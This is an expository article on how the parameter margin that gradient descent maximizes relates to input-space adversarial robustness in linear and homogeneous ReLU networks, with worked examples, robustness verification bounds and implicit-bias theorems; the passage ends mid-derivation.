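# Parameter-space margin and input-space robustness in homogeneous neural networks

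## Two quantities called margin

A classifier's margin measures how far it is from making a mistake on its training examples. Research on neural networks uses the word for two quantities. The parameter margin compares a network's outputs on the training examples with the size of its weights. The input margin is the distance an example has to move before the network puts it in the other class. Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, tends to raise the parameter margin. Adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly so that a network misclassifies it, succeed where the input margin is small. The two margins are equal for a linear classifier under Euclidean distance, so it was natural to hope that training which raises a neural network's parameter margin would also raise its input margin.

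Some authors still conflate the two margins. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) write in the introduction to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that the margin which training maximizes "dictates the distance to the decision boundary", although they also cite settings where this connection fails. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) conclude in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that robustness and margin maximization in parameter space "do not align, and can even contradict each other".

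### Classifiers, losses and perturbations

In binary classification, the training set consists of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a vector of d numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. A network with parameters θ maps an input x to a real number f(θ; x), whose sign is the predicted class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(θ; x) = 0. The product y·f(θ; x), called the score of the correct class, is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

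A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function σ(z) = max(0, z), which the network applies to each coordinate separately. With one hidden layer of k neurons it computes

f(θ; x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, k,

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the bias of neuron j, and vⱼ is its output weight. Training lowers a loss that depends on the score q = y·f(θ; x) of each example. The two losses that matter here are the exponential loss e^(−q) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−q)). Both approach zero as q grows and never reach it, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights long after the network has classified every training example correctly. That late phase of training is where margins come in.

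An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ such that the network classifies x correctly and x + δ incorrectly. Its size depends on the norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 grey image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 78.4 in ℓ1, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. Changing one pixel by 1 gives size 1 in all three. The ℓ∞ size never exceeds the ℓ2 size, which never exceeds the ℓ1 size, and a network's input margins in the three norms fall in the same order. But the ℓ1 margin can be up to d times the ℓ∞ margin, where d is the input dimension, so a statement about robustness means little unless it specifies the norm.

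### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x) for every θ and every x.

The two-layer ReLU network above has order 2. Since σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c, each neuron's term becomes

c·vⱼ σ(c·wⱼ·x + c·bⱼ) = c² vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

with one factor of c from the output weight and one from inside the ReLU. The hidden biases do no harm, because they scale together with the weights beside them. A bias on the output would spoil the property: it would grow by c while everything else grew by c². In deeper networks the same count rules out biases in every layer after the first. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, accordingly keep only the first layer's biases when they make a four-layer convolutional network homogeneous for their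 experiments. For such networks the order is the number of layers. It also depends on which numbers count as parameters. Smorodinsky and colleagues freeze the output weights of a two-layer network and train only the hidden layer, which leaves a network of order 1.

Because the network is homogeneous, scaling θ by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. This factor is positive, so the sign of f(θ; x), and therefore the decision boundary, depends only on the direction of θ. Raw scores still grow without limit as the norm of θ increases, so a meaningful margin has to divide them by a power of that norm.

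### The two definitions

For a homogeneous network of order L,

parameter margin = minᵢ yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L

input margin = minᵢ inf { ‖δ‖ : sign f(θ; xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ }

where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean norm of all the parameters together and ‖δ‖ is whichever norm one has chosen for perturbations. Lyu and Li call the first quantity the normalized margin. Smorodinsky and colleagues call the second the robustness margin.

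Maximizing the parameter margin is equivalent to solving the max-margin problem, which is to minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example. If θ classifies all the examples correctly and its smallest score is q, multiplying θ by q^(−1/L) brings the smallest score to exactly 1. Half the squared norm is then ½·(parameter margin)^(−2/L), which falls as the parameter margin rises. Gradient descent on these losses moves θ towards the direction of a KKT point of this problem, a point that satisfies its first-order optimality conditions.

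The parameter margin measures the network's output at the training points relative to the parameter norm. The formula does not include where f crosses zero or the shape of f between those points. The input margin depends on where the decision boundary lies relative to the training points, so two networks with the same boundary have the same input margin even if their outputs and weights differ.

A network small enough to check by hand makes the difference visible. Take the training set that Smorodinsky and colleagues use, with x = −1 labelled −1 and x = 1 labelled +1, and the two-layer network

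f(x) = σ(x) − σ(−x) = x.

The network's hidden weights are 1 and −1, its output weights are 1 and −1, and its biases are zero. The squared norm is 4 and the score of each example is 1, so the parameter margin is 1/4. The decision boundary is at x = 0, and the input margin is 1.

Multiplying every parameter by 3 changes the scores to 9 and the squared norm to 36. The parameter margin is still 1/4, and the boundary does not move.

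We can also add two hidden neurons to the original network, both with incoming weight s, and with output weights s and −s. Their contributions, s·σ(sx) and −s·σ(sx), cancel at every x, so the network computes the same function as before, but its squared norm is now 4 + 4s².

| Network | Score of each example | Squared norm | Parameter margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
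| All parameters multiplied by 3 | 9 | 36 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Cancelling pair added, s = 1 | 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Cancelling pair added, s = 3 | 1 | 40 | 1/40 | 1 |

Choosing s appropriately makes the parameter margin arbitrarily close to zero without changing any prediction, so a small parameter margin is not evidence of a small input margin. For training, the more important question is whether a network with a large parameter margin can have a small input margin. The example does not answer this, because a method that maximizes the parameter margin would remove the cancelling pair, which only adds norm. Answering it requires networks that compute different functions, and Vardi and colleagues provided such networks in 2022.

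Dividing by a different norm does not remove the dependence on parameterization. For networks whose output scales separately with each layer's weights, Lyu and Li prefer to divide the smallest score by the product of the layers' norms. This layer-wise margin is 1/2 in the example. Doubling the hidden weights and halving the output weights leaves it unchanged but lowers the version with the total norm from 1/4 to 2/17. However, the cancelling pair with s = 1 still halves the layer-wise margin, to 1/4. Values of the parameter margin are also hard to interpret in isolation. Lyu and Li's convolutional network ended training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a layer-wise margin of about 0.001, which is not a distance in pixels or any other unit.

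The parameter margin is also not the size of the smallest weight change that would cause an error. That size concerns faults in the stored parameters, which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) separates from all questions about changed inputs.

### Measuring an input margin

Computing a parameter margin takes one pass through the training set. There is no comparably simple formula for the input margin of a network with thousands of neurons, so in practice researchers compute upper and lower bounds on it.

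Attacks provide the upper bound. An attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss and projects the result back into the ball of allowed perturbations. If the search succeeds, the size of the perturbation it found is an upper bound on that example's distance to the boundary, and hence on the input margin, which is the minimum over all examples. A failed search does not establish robustness, because it may have missed a better perturbation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, contrasts attacks with certificates on this point. Lyu and Li measured ℓ2 distances with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, so their robustness figures are upper estimates. When they reran the attack with other settings, the curves kept their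 shapes and relative positions, which gives some support to comparisons between their networks but does not prove any of the distances.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of size up to r, in a stated norm, changes the prediction, and r is then a lower bound on the distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, show how such a proof can work. For a given ball around the input, their method Fast-Lin first bounds the value z that enters each ReLU between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron passes z on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero. When l < 0 < u, the method encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

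u/(u − l)·z ≤ σ(z) ≤ u/(u − l)·(z − l).

The method combines the linear bounds on every neuron, layer by layer, into linear bounds on the network's output over the whole ball. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is positive, the ball contains no adversarial perturbation, and one can try a larger radius.

The approximation introduces slack at every neuron of the third kind. On small networks, where exact values could be computed, Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin and a companion method based on slopes gave radii two to three times too small but ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver. The gap between lower and upper bounds can be larger. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares the two in the ℓ∞ norm on ten MNIST images. The certified lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from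 projected gradient descent, both for networks with ordinary training and for those trained against attacks. Ten images is a small sample, but a factor of 5 is enough to reverse a ranking of two networks. Papers also differ in their terms. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), which covers all three norms, uses "local robustness bound" for the exact distance around one input and "certified lower bound" for what a faster, incomplete verifier can prove.

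The distance from an example's representation in the last hidden layer to the decision boundary in that space resembles the input margin but takes less computation. Because the network's last layer is linear, this distance has a closed-form formula. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls it the margin in the feature space and distinguishes it from the input-space margin, since a small change in the input may cause a large change in the features.

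Exact computation is possible in principle, because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space and a program can go through the regions one by one. But with ℓ layers of at most n neurons and d inputs, the number of regions can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d). Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that this brute-force search is essentially the best possible in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory. Weng and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest ℓ1 perturbation within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is now the total number of neurons.

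Although verification is hard in the worst case, current verifiers settle most questions about networks of moderate size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of α,β-CROWN, the competition's winning tool, on six convolutional image classifiers. The tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness checks and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%. For one network the share was 14.33%. The networks were trained with methods designed to make robustness provable, and each check covered a single ℓ∞ radius between 1/255 and 8/255. Finding an exact margin would take a series of such checks for every image.

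### What counts as a large input margin

The training data limit the input margin. Let D be the distance between the two closest examples with opposite labels. A network that classifies both correctly has a positive output at one and a negative output at the other, so its output is zero somewhere on the segment between them. That point lies within D/2 of one of the examples, so no network can have an input margin above D/2. This bound holds in any norm, as long as D is measured in the same norm. An input margin is large when it is comparable to D/2.

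For the examples at −1 and 1, the ceiling is 1, and the network f(x) = x attains it. Vardi and colleagues work with inputs on a sphere of radius √d, so their coordinates are of roughly unit size. Two such points are at most 2√d apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the input margin can grow at most in proportion to √d. If the examples are nearly orthogonal, as random points on a high-dimensional sphere are, their distances are close to √(2d) and the ceiling is about 0.7√d, or roughly 20 for d = 784. If a network's ℓ2 input margin on such data stayed at 2 as d grew, the network would count as non-robust, even though a single pixel usually changes by less than 2.

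## To 2018: linear classifiers and linear networks

The input margin of a linear classifier has an exact formula, so linear models are the natural place to compare it with the parameter margin. The formula also shows how much the input margin depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

### The distance to a hyperplane

Let f(x) = w·x + b, and take an example with a positive score q = y·f(x). A perturbation δ changes the score by y·w·δ, regardless of x. An attacker therefore needs a δ that lowers the score by q. How large it has to be depends on the dual norm of w, which is the largest change in output that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

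‖w‖* = max { w·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }.

A perturbation of size r lowers the score by at most r‖w‖*, and some perturbation of that size achieves it. The score can therefore reach zero once r = q/‖w‖*, and

distance from x to the boundary = y·(w·x + b) / ‖w‖*.

The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓp* norm, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. For the three usual norms this gives:

- Against ℓ2 perturbations the distance is q/‖w‖₂, and the cheapest attack moves x straight along w.
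- Against ℓ∞ perturbations the distance is q/‖w‖₁. The attack shifts every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight.
- Against ℓ1 perturbations the distance is q/‖w‖∞. The attack spends everything on the one coordinate with the largest weight.

The formula predates the study of adversarial examples. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) used an explicit projection of a point onto a plane in any norm to fit separating planes to data that no plane separates perfectly.

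For a single linear classifier, going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ multiplies every example's distance to the decision boundary by the same factor, ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, so the most vulnerable example stays the same. The factor differs between classifiers, however, so comparisons between them can change with the norm. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives an example using robustness curves, which plot the error rate against the permitted perturbation size. On the data distribution it uses, the curves of two linear classifiers cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

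### How far a Euclidean margin carries over to other norms

A linear classifier without a bias is a homogeneous network of order 1, so its parameter margin is minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖₂. This equals the ℓ2 input margin, so maximizing one maximizes the other.

The ℓ∞ input margin has ‖w‖₁ in the denominator instead. Since ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d·‖w‖₂, a classifier's ℓ∞ margin lies between its ℓ2 margin divided by √d and its ℓ2 margin. Suppose that w₂ has the largest ℓ2 margin on some training set and w∞ the largest ℓ∞ margin. Then

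ℓ∞ margin of w₂ ≥ (ℓ2 margin of w₂)/√d ≥ (ℓ2 margin of w∞)/√d ≥ (ℓ∞ margin of w∞)/√d.

So the Euclidean max-margin classifier's ℓ∞ margin can be smaller than the best possible, but by a factor of at most √d, which is 28 for a 28-by-28 image.

Comparing three weight vectors on a small training set shows the ranking change. The set contains x = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) with label +1 and −x with label −1.

| Weights w | Score | ℓ1 input margin | ℓ2 input margin | ℓ∞ input margin |
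|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 6 | 2.68 | 1.20 |

A different classifier is most robust under each norm, and each reaches the maximum possible robustness, which is half the distance between the two examples in that norm. The Euclidean max-margin classifier, in the second row, uses all five coordinates, which helps against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all five coordinates at once, but four of those shifts have no effect on the classifier in the first row.

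The loss in ℓ∞ margin grows with the dimension. If x is instead (10, 1, …, 1), with a hundred ones, the Euclidean max-margin classifier has an ℓ∞ margin of 200/110, about 1.8, while the classifier that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 10. For vectors of the form (√(d−1), 1, …, 1), the first margin is smaller than the second by a factor of (1 + √(d−1))/2, roughly half the general bound.

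### Gradient descent finds the Euclidean max-margin classifier

Nothing in the logistic loss mentions a margin. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, so that the data are linearly separable, then infinitely many do, and scaling any of them up drives the loss towards zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which one gradient descent picks. For a smooth loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, a sufficiently small fixed step size and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

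w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the solution of the max-margin problem. The remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t. The weights therefore diverge, while their direction converges to that of ŵ.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. With the exponential loss, example i contributes yᵢxᵢ to each update with weight e^(−qᵢ), where qᵢ is its current score. As the model's weights grow, so do the scores, and the examples with the smallest scores dominate the update. An example with a score of 20 has e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the weight of one with a score of 30. In the limit, w is a positive combination of only the lowest-scoring examples, which are the support vectors. This is the first-order optimality condition of the max-margin problem. The problem is convex for a linear classifier, so a KKT point is a global optimum.

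The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible margin falls only like 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues take this as a reason to keep training after the loss is tiny, since the margin may still be improving substantially.

Their theorem covers classifiers without a bias. A bias b can be included by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, but then gradient descent minimizes ‖w‖² + b², whereas the distance formula contains only ‖w‖. This difference can matter even in one dimension. With one example labelled −1 at x = −1 and another labelled +1 at x = 9, the largest possible input margin is 5, with the boundary at x = 4. This requires w = 0.2 and b = −0.8, which give w² + b² = 0.68. Gradient descent on both parameters instead converges to the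 direction of w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which give w² + b² = 0.5. This puts the boundary at x = 1, where the input margin is only 2, even though the parameter margin is larger (1.41 against 1.21). Subtracting the mean from the data moves the examples to −5 and 5 and removes the discrepancy. The two margins are equal when a linear classifier's parameters are exactly the coefficients of the inputs, but adding a bias can make them differ.

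### Other algorithms maximize other margins

Gradient descent is one case of steepest descent, which chooses each step to lower the loss as much as possible for the step's length in a given norm. With the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the negative gradient. With the ℓ1 norm, the step changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative in magnitude, a method called coordinate descent. With the ℓ∞ norm, steepest descent becomes sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

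*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the theorem to all of these. On separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ drives minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖ to its largest possible value γ from any starting point, provided the step sizes are below a stated bound.

The argument is short if the steps are infinitely small. Let u be a classifier of norm 1 whose smallest score is γ, and let 𝓛 be the sum of the losses e^(−qᵢ). Moving along u lowers the loss at the rate Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) yᵢ u·xᵢ, which is at least γ𝓛, so the dual norm of the gradient is, by definition, also at least γ𝓛. Steepest descent lowers the loss at a rate equal to that dual norm per unit of distance travelled, so log(1/𝓛) rises by at least γ per unit of distance. The smallest score is at least log(1/𝓛), because its term e^(−q) is part of 𝓛, and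 ‖w‖ grows by no more than the distance travelled. The ratio of the smallest score to ‖w‖ must therefore approach γ.

In the example with x = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), the gradient is always a multiple of x. Starting from zero, gradient descent therefore moves along (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), coordinate descent increases only the first weight, and sign gradient descent moves along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). These three directions are the rows of the table.

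The norm on the weights is dual to the norm on input perturbations. Coordinate descent is steepest descent in the ℓ1 norm. It maximizes the score relative to ‖w‖₁, which by the distance formula is the input margin against ℓ∞ perturbations. Sign gradient descent, which uses the ℓ∞ norm for its steps, maximizes the input margin against ℓ1 perturbations. The two norms coincide only for gradient descent, where both are ℓ2.

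Gunasekar and colleagues also found exceptions to this pattern. With the squared loss, steepest descent may not reach the solution of smallest norm, even with infinitely small steps. Coordinate descent that takes the best possible step each time can violate the step-size bound and converge to a different direction. AdaGrad rescales each weight's step by its past gradients, so the early gradients have a lasting effect and the limit can depend on the initialization and the step size. No fixed norm describes the outcome of such a method. Work from 2024 onwards extends the analysis of steepest descent to non-linear networks.

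### Linear networks: the same functions with other parameters

A linear network has several layers but no ReLU or other non-linearity. It computes f(θ; x) = β·x, where the vector β is a product of the layers' weights. The function is linear in x, so the distance formula applies to β. However, gradient descent acts on the parameters, which are the weights of the individual layers.

Three linear network architectures can each represent every linear function. A fully connected network multiplies the input by unrestricted weight matrices. In a diagonal network, each hidden neuron receives input from only one neuron, so with two layers of weights u and v, the linear predictor has coefficients βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. A full-width convolutional network circularly convolves the input with a filter of the same length, then applies a linear output layer.

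Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, asked which β gradient descent finds in each. They first showed that gradient descent again leads towards the max-margin problem, now with the norm of all the layers' weights, ‖θ‖, in place of ‖w‖. The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and the gradients converge in direction. The problem's implications for the function depend on the smallest ‖θ‖² with which the network can compute a given β.

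A two-layer diagonal network with weights u and v represents the linear predictor β when uⱼvⱼ = βⱼ for every coordinate j. For each coordinate, uⱼ² + vⱼ² ≥ 2|uⱼvⱼ| = 2|βⱼ|, with equality when |uⱼ| = |vⱼ| = √|βⱼ|. Summing over the coordinates, the minimum of ‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂² is 2‖β‖₁.

In a two-layer fully connected linear network, β = Wv for a matrix W and a vector v. If ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, then ‖W‖² + ‖v‖² ≥ 2‖W‖‖v‖ ≥ 2‖Wv‖₂ = 2‖β‖₂. A network with a single active hidden neuron, whose incoming weights point along β, can attain this bound.

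**Two-layer convolutional networks.** The Fourier transform expresses a vector β as a sum of waves, and the Fourier coefficients β̂ give their amplitudes and phases. The transform turns circular convolution into coefficient-by-coefficient multiplication and, with suitable scaling, preserves the Euclidean norm. The convolutional network is therefore diagonal in Fourier coordinates, and the minimum is 2‖β̂‖₁.

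The squared Euclidean norm of the parameters thus becomes three different norms of β, and each corresponds to a different kind of perturbation.

| Architecture | Smallest ‖θ‖² for a given β, two layers | The same for L layers | Perturbation norm whose input margin is largest, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2‖β‖₂ | L‖β‖₂^(2/L) | ℓ2 |
| Diagonal | 2‖β‖₁ | L·Σⱼ\|βⱼ\|^(2/L) | ℓ∞ |
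| Convolutional | 2‖β̂‖₁ | L·Σⱼ\|β̂ⱼ\|^(2/L) | ℓ∞ of the Fourier coefficients |

"Euclidean" in "Euclidean parameter margin" refers to the norm used to measure the parameters, and does not determine which perturbations the network resists. For example, a diagonal network that minimizes the Euclidean norm of its parameters has the best possible input margin against ℓ∞ perturbations.

The Fourier-ℓ∞ size of a perturbation is the size of its largest Fourier coefficient, so it is small for a change spread over all frequencies and large for one concentrated on a single frequency. In an image with 784 pixels, changing one pixel by 1 has a Fourier-ℓ∞ size of 1/28, about 0.04, while brightening every pixel by 0.1 has a size of 2.8.

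The training set with x = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and −x gives a different minimum-norm solution for each architecture, and these are the same three weight vectors as before. For the convolutional network, the β that needs the smallest parameter norm is constant because the largest Fourier coefficient of x belongs to the constant wave.

| Two-layer network | Direction of β | Parameter margin | ℓ2 input margin | ℓ∞ input margin |
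|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| Convolutional | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.34 | 2.68 | 1.20 |
| Diagonal | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The diagonal network has the smallest parameter margin of the three but the largest ℓ∞ input margin. Parameter margins of different architectures are not comparable, because each is half the input margin in that architecture's own norm. They are more useful within one architecture, where they give a lower bound on the input margin. Since ‖θ‖² is at least twice the relevant norm of β, a two-layer linear network's input margin in that norm is at least twice its parameter margin.

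### What the theorems on linear networks leave open

The table describes global solutions of the max-margin problem, but the general theorem guarantees only a KKT point, which may not be a global solution. In the five-dimensional example, the two-layer diagonal network with u = v = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) classifies both examples with a score of 1 and satisfies the first-order conditions. Yet it relies on one of the weaker coordinates, and its ℓ∞ input margin is 1 instead of 2. Gradient descent that starts with u₁ = v₁ = 0 never uses the first coordinate, because the gradient of each of these weights is proportional to the other weight.

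Gunasekar and colleagues therefore proved separate theorems about β itself. Their results hold for almost all separable data sets and initializations, under their convergence assumptions. A fully connected network of any depth reaches the minimal ‖β‖₂, and a two-layer convolutional network reaches the minimal ‖β̂‖₁. For diagonal networks, they derived the norm in the main text but stated no separate convergence theorem there. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) nevertheless credits the paper with showing that gradient descent on diagonal networks favours sparse predictors. Later work, including *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020), weakened the convergence assumptions.

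For fully connected networks of any depth, the minimum is an increasing function of ‖β‖₂. With three or more layers, diagonal and convolutional networks minimize a sum of powers |βⱼ|^(2/L) or |β̂ⱼ|^(2/L) with an exponent below 1. This favours sparse solutions even more strongly, but it removes the link to robustness. Every dual norm is convex and this expression no longer is, so it is not the dual of any perturbation norm. The problem also has many stationary points, and the theorem for deep convolutional networks guarantees convergence only to one of these, which may not be the global minimum.

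Practical convolutional filters are much narrower than the image, and the paper leaves open which norm of β a linear network with such filters minimizes. The result that depth has no effect in fully connected linear networks also holds only for a single output. Networks with several outputs learn a matrix instead of a vector, and earlier results on matrices imply that two fully connected layers minimize the sum of its singular values, while a single layer minimizes the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

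### Choosing robustness through the optimizer or the architecture

These results suggest that one could obtain robustness without adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs, by choosing the optimizer or the architecture according to the expected attack. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea. Part of the connection was already known in robust optimization, a field that plans for the worst case within given bounds on uncertain data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, had shown that training a support vector machine with a norm penalty is equivalent to a robust optimization problem. Faghri and colleagues used the equivalence between the linear classifier with the largest input margin and the one with the smallest dual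 norm, which they took from a 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. Combined with the two theorems of 2018, this equivalence shows which optimizer or architecture suits which attack.

They tested the matching on synthetic data. They drew inputs from a 100-dimensional normal distribution, labeled them with a random linear classifier, and varied the number of training examples from 100 down to about 3. They tuned each method's settings and trained it for up to 10,000 steps on three random seeds. For each trained model, they searched for the largest perturbation size at which it still classified all training examples correctly, and compared that size with the optimum from a convex solver.

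Coordinate descent found the most robust classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, and sign gradient descent did so against ℓ1 attacks. For ℓ2 attacks, the optimal method in theory is gradient descent. The paper's discussion says coordinate descent instead, apparently by mistake, since this contradicts the paper's corollary. A small explicit penalty on the matching norm of the weights, such as an ℓ1 penalty for ℓ∞ attacks, also worked. The gaps between methods widened as the number of examples fell relative to the dimension, since fewer examples leave more classifiers to choose from. A two-layer linear convolutional network slowly approached the optimum against Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks, but a small gap remained at the end of training. Adversarial training reached the same solutions only when the experimenters gave it the largest achievable perturbation size in advance.

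This is good evidence that the asymptotic theorems describe training runs of realistic length, at least for linear models on small data sets. It concerns robustness around the training examples, as the definition of the input margin does, and robustness on new inputs is a separate matter. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied it for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε. They derived upper bounds on the error on perturbed test inputs for classifiers with a small ℓ1 norm and for classifiers with a small ℓ2 norm. Suppose that the true classifier and the inputs both have only k sizeable coordinates out of d. With m examples, and ignoring constants, the bounds are

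(k√(log d) + εk)/√m for ℓ1 and (k + ε√(kd))/√m for ℓ2.

Without an attack they are close. With one, the ℓ2 bound acquires a term that grows with the dimension, so the matched norm wins. But if the true classifier uses all d coordinates while each input has only k sizeable ones, the bounds become

(d√(log d) + εd)/√m for ℓ1 and (√(kd) + εd)/√m for ℓ2,

and the ℓ2 norm has the better guarantee even against ℓ∞ attacks. Comparing upper bounds does not settle which classifier does better on a particular data set. Still, they show that the largest ℓ∞ margin on the training set need not be the best route to ℓ∞ robustness on new data.

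Faghri and colleagues also tried their ideas on deep networks, but the evidence there is much thinner. They attacked published models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using perturbations with limited Fourier coefficients. Most of these models had undergone adversarial training against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations. At a Fourier-ℓ∞ size of 20/255, all of them had almost zero accuracy. Against a model with standard training, an attack restricted to low frequencies needed a size of 50/255 in an example where other attacks succeeded at 8/255. The results show that robustness in one norm gave these models little protection in another, but the experiments did not test whether gradient descent gives deep convolutional networks a large Fourier margin.

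In linear models, a smaller penalty brought the classifier closer to maximal robustness, but another experiment found the opposite for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Robustness fell as the penalty shrank in TRADES, a training method that penalizes changes in the network's predictions under attack. The paper suggests that larger networks and longer training might restore the linear pattern, but does not test this.

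Their appendix identifies the step of the proof that fails. If a non-linear network happens to be linear in a large enough neighbourhood of a training input x, the distance from x to the boundary is

y·f(θ; x) / ‖∇f(θ; x)‖*,

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input. For a linear classifier the gradient is the same vector w at every x, so a single norm of w converts all scores into distances. For a non-linear network, Faghri and colleagues have to assume that the gradient norm is constant near the data before they can reduce maximal robustness to a margin problem. A ReLU network's gradient changes from one linear region to the next, and two training examples with equal scores can lie at very different distances from the boundary.

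## 2019–2020: what gradient descent maximizes in a homogeneous network

In linear networks, gradient descent moves the parameters towards solving a max-margin problem. Lyu and Li proved in 2019 that the same holds for homogeneous ReLU networks. They also proved that the loss goes to zero, which Gunasekar and colleagues had assumed.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main version of the theorem concerns gradient flow. The parameters move with velocity −∇𝓛(θ), where 𝓛 = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) is the total exponential loss and qᵢ = yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) is the score of example i. There are four assumptions:

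- The network is homogeneous of some order L > 0.
- For each fixed input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the parameters and obeys the chain rule along the training path. ReLU networks meet this technical condition.
- The loss has an exponential tail, like the exponential and logistic losses.
- At some time t₀ the total loss is below 1 (below log 2 for the logistic loss).

The last assumption implies that the network classifies every training example correctly, since if the total is below 1, each e^(−qᵢ) is below 1 and each qᵢ is above 0. It is slightly stronger than correct classification, because two examples with scores of 0.5 are both correct but have a total loss of 1.21. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches t₀. Once it does, the conclusions hold regardless of the network's width, its initialization or the data.

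### The smoothed margin

The parameter margin itself can fall during training, because it depends on only the lowest of the scores, while gradient flow lowers the total loss. Suppose a linear classifier w·x has 101 training examples, all with label +1: one at (1, 0) and a hundred at (0, 1). The two scores are then w₁ and w₂. If training starts at w = (10, 10.1), w₂ initially grows about 90 times as fast as w₁, because a hundred examples contribute to its gradient. The norm grows while the lowest score hardly changes, so the parameter margin drops.

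Lyu and Li therefore follow a smoothed margin, in which the logarithm of the loss replaces the lowest score:

smoothed margin = log(1/𝓛) / ‖θ‖^L.

In the example, the equations of gradient flow have an exact solution, which gives these values:

| Time | w₁ | w₂ | Parameter margin | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.704 | 0.386 |
| 2,000 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 0.633 | 0.479 |
| 60,000 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 0.587 | 0.542 |
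| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 23.0 | 0.625 | 0.601 |

Both margins tend to 0.707, the largest possible value, but only the smoothed margin rises all the way.

The two must approach each other in general. The loss is a sum of n terms, the largest of which is e^(−q), where q is the lowest score. It therefore lies between e^(−q) and n·e^(−q), and taking logarithms gives

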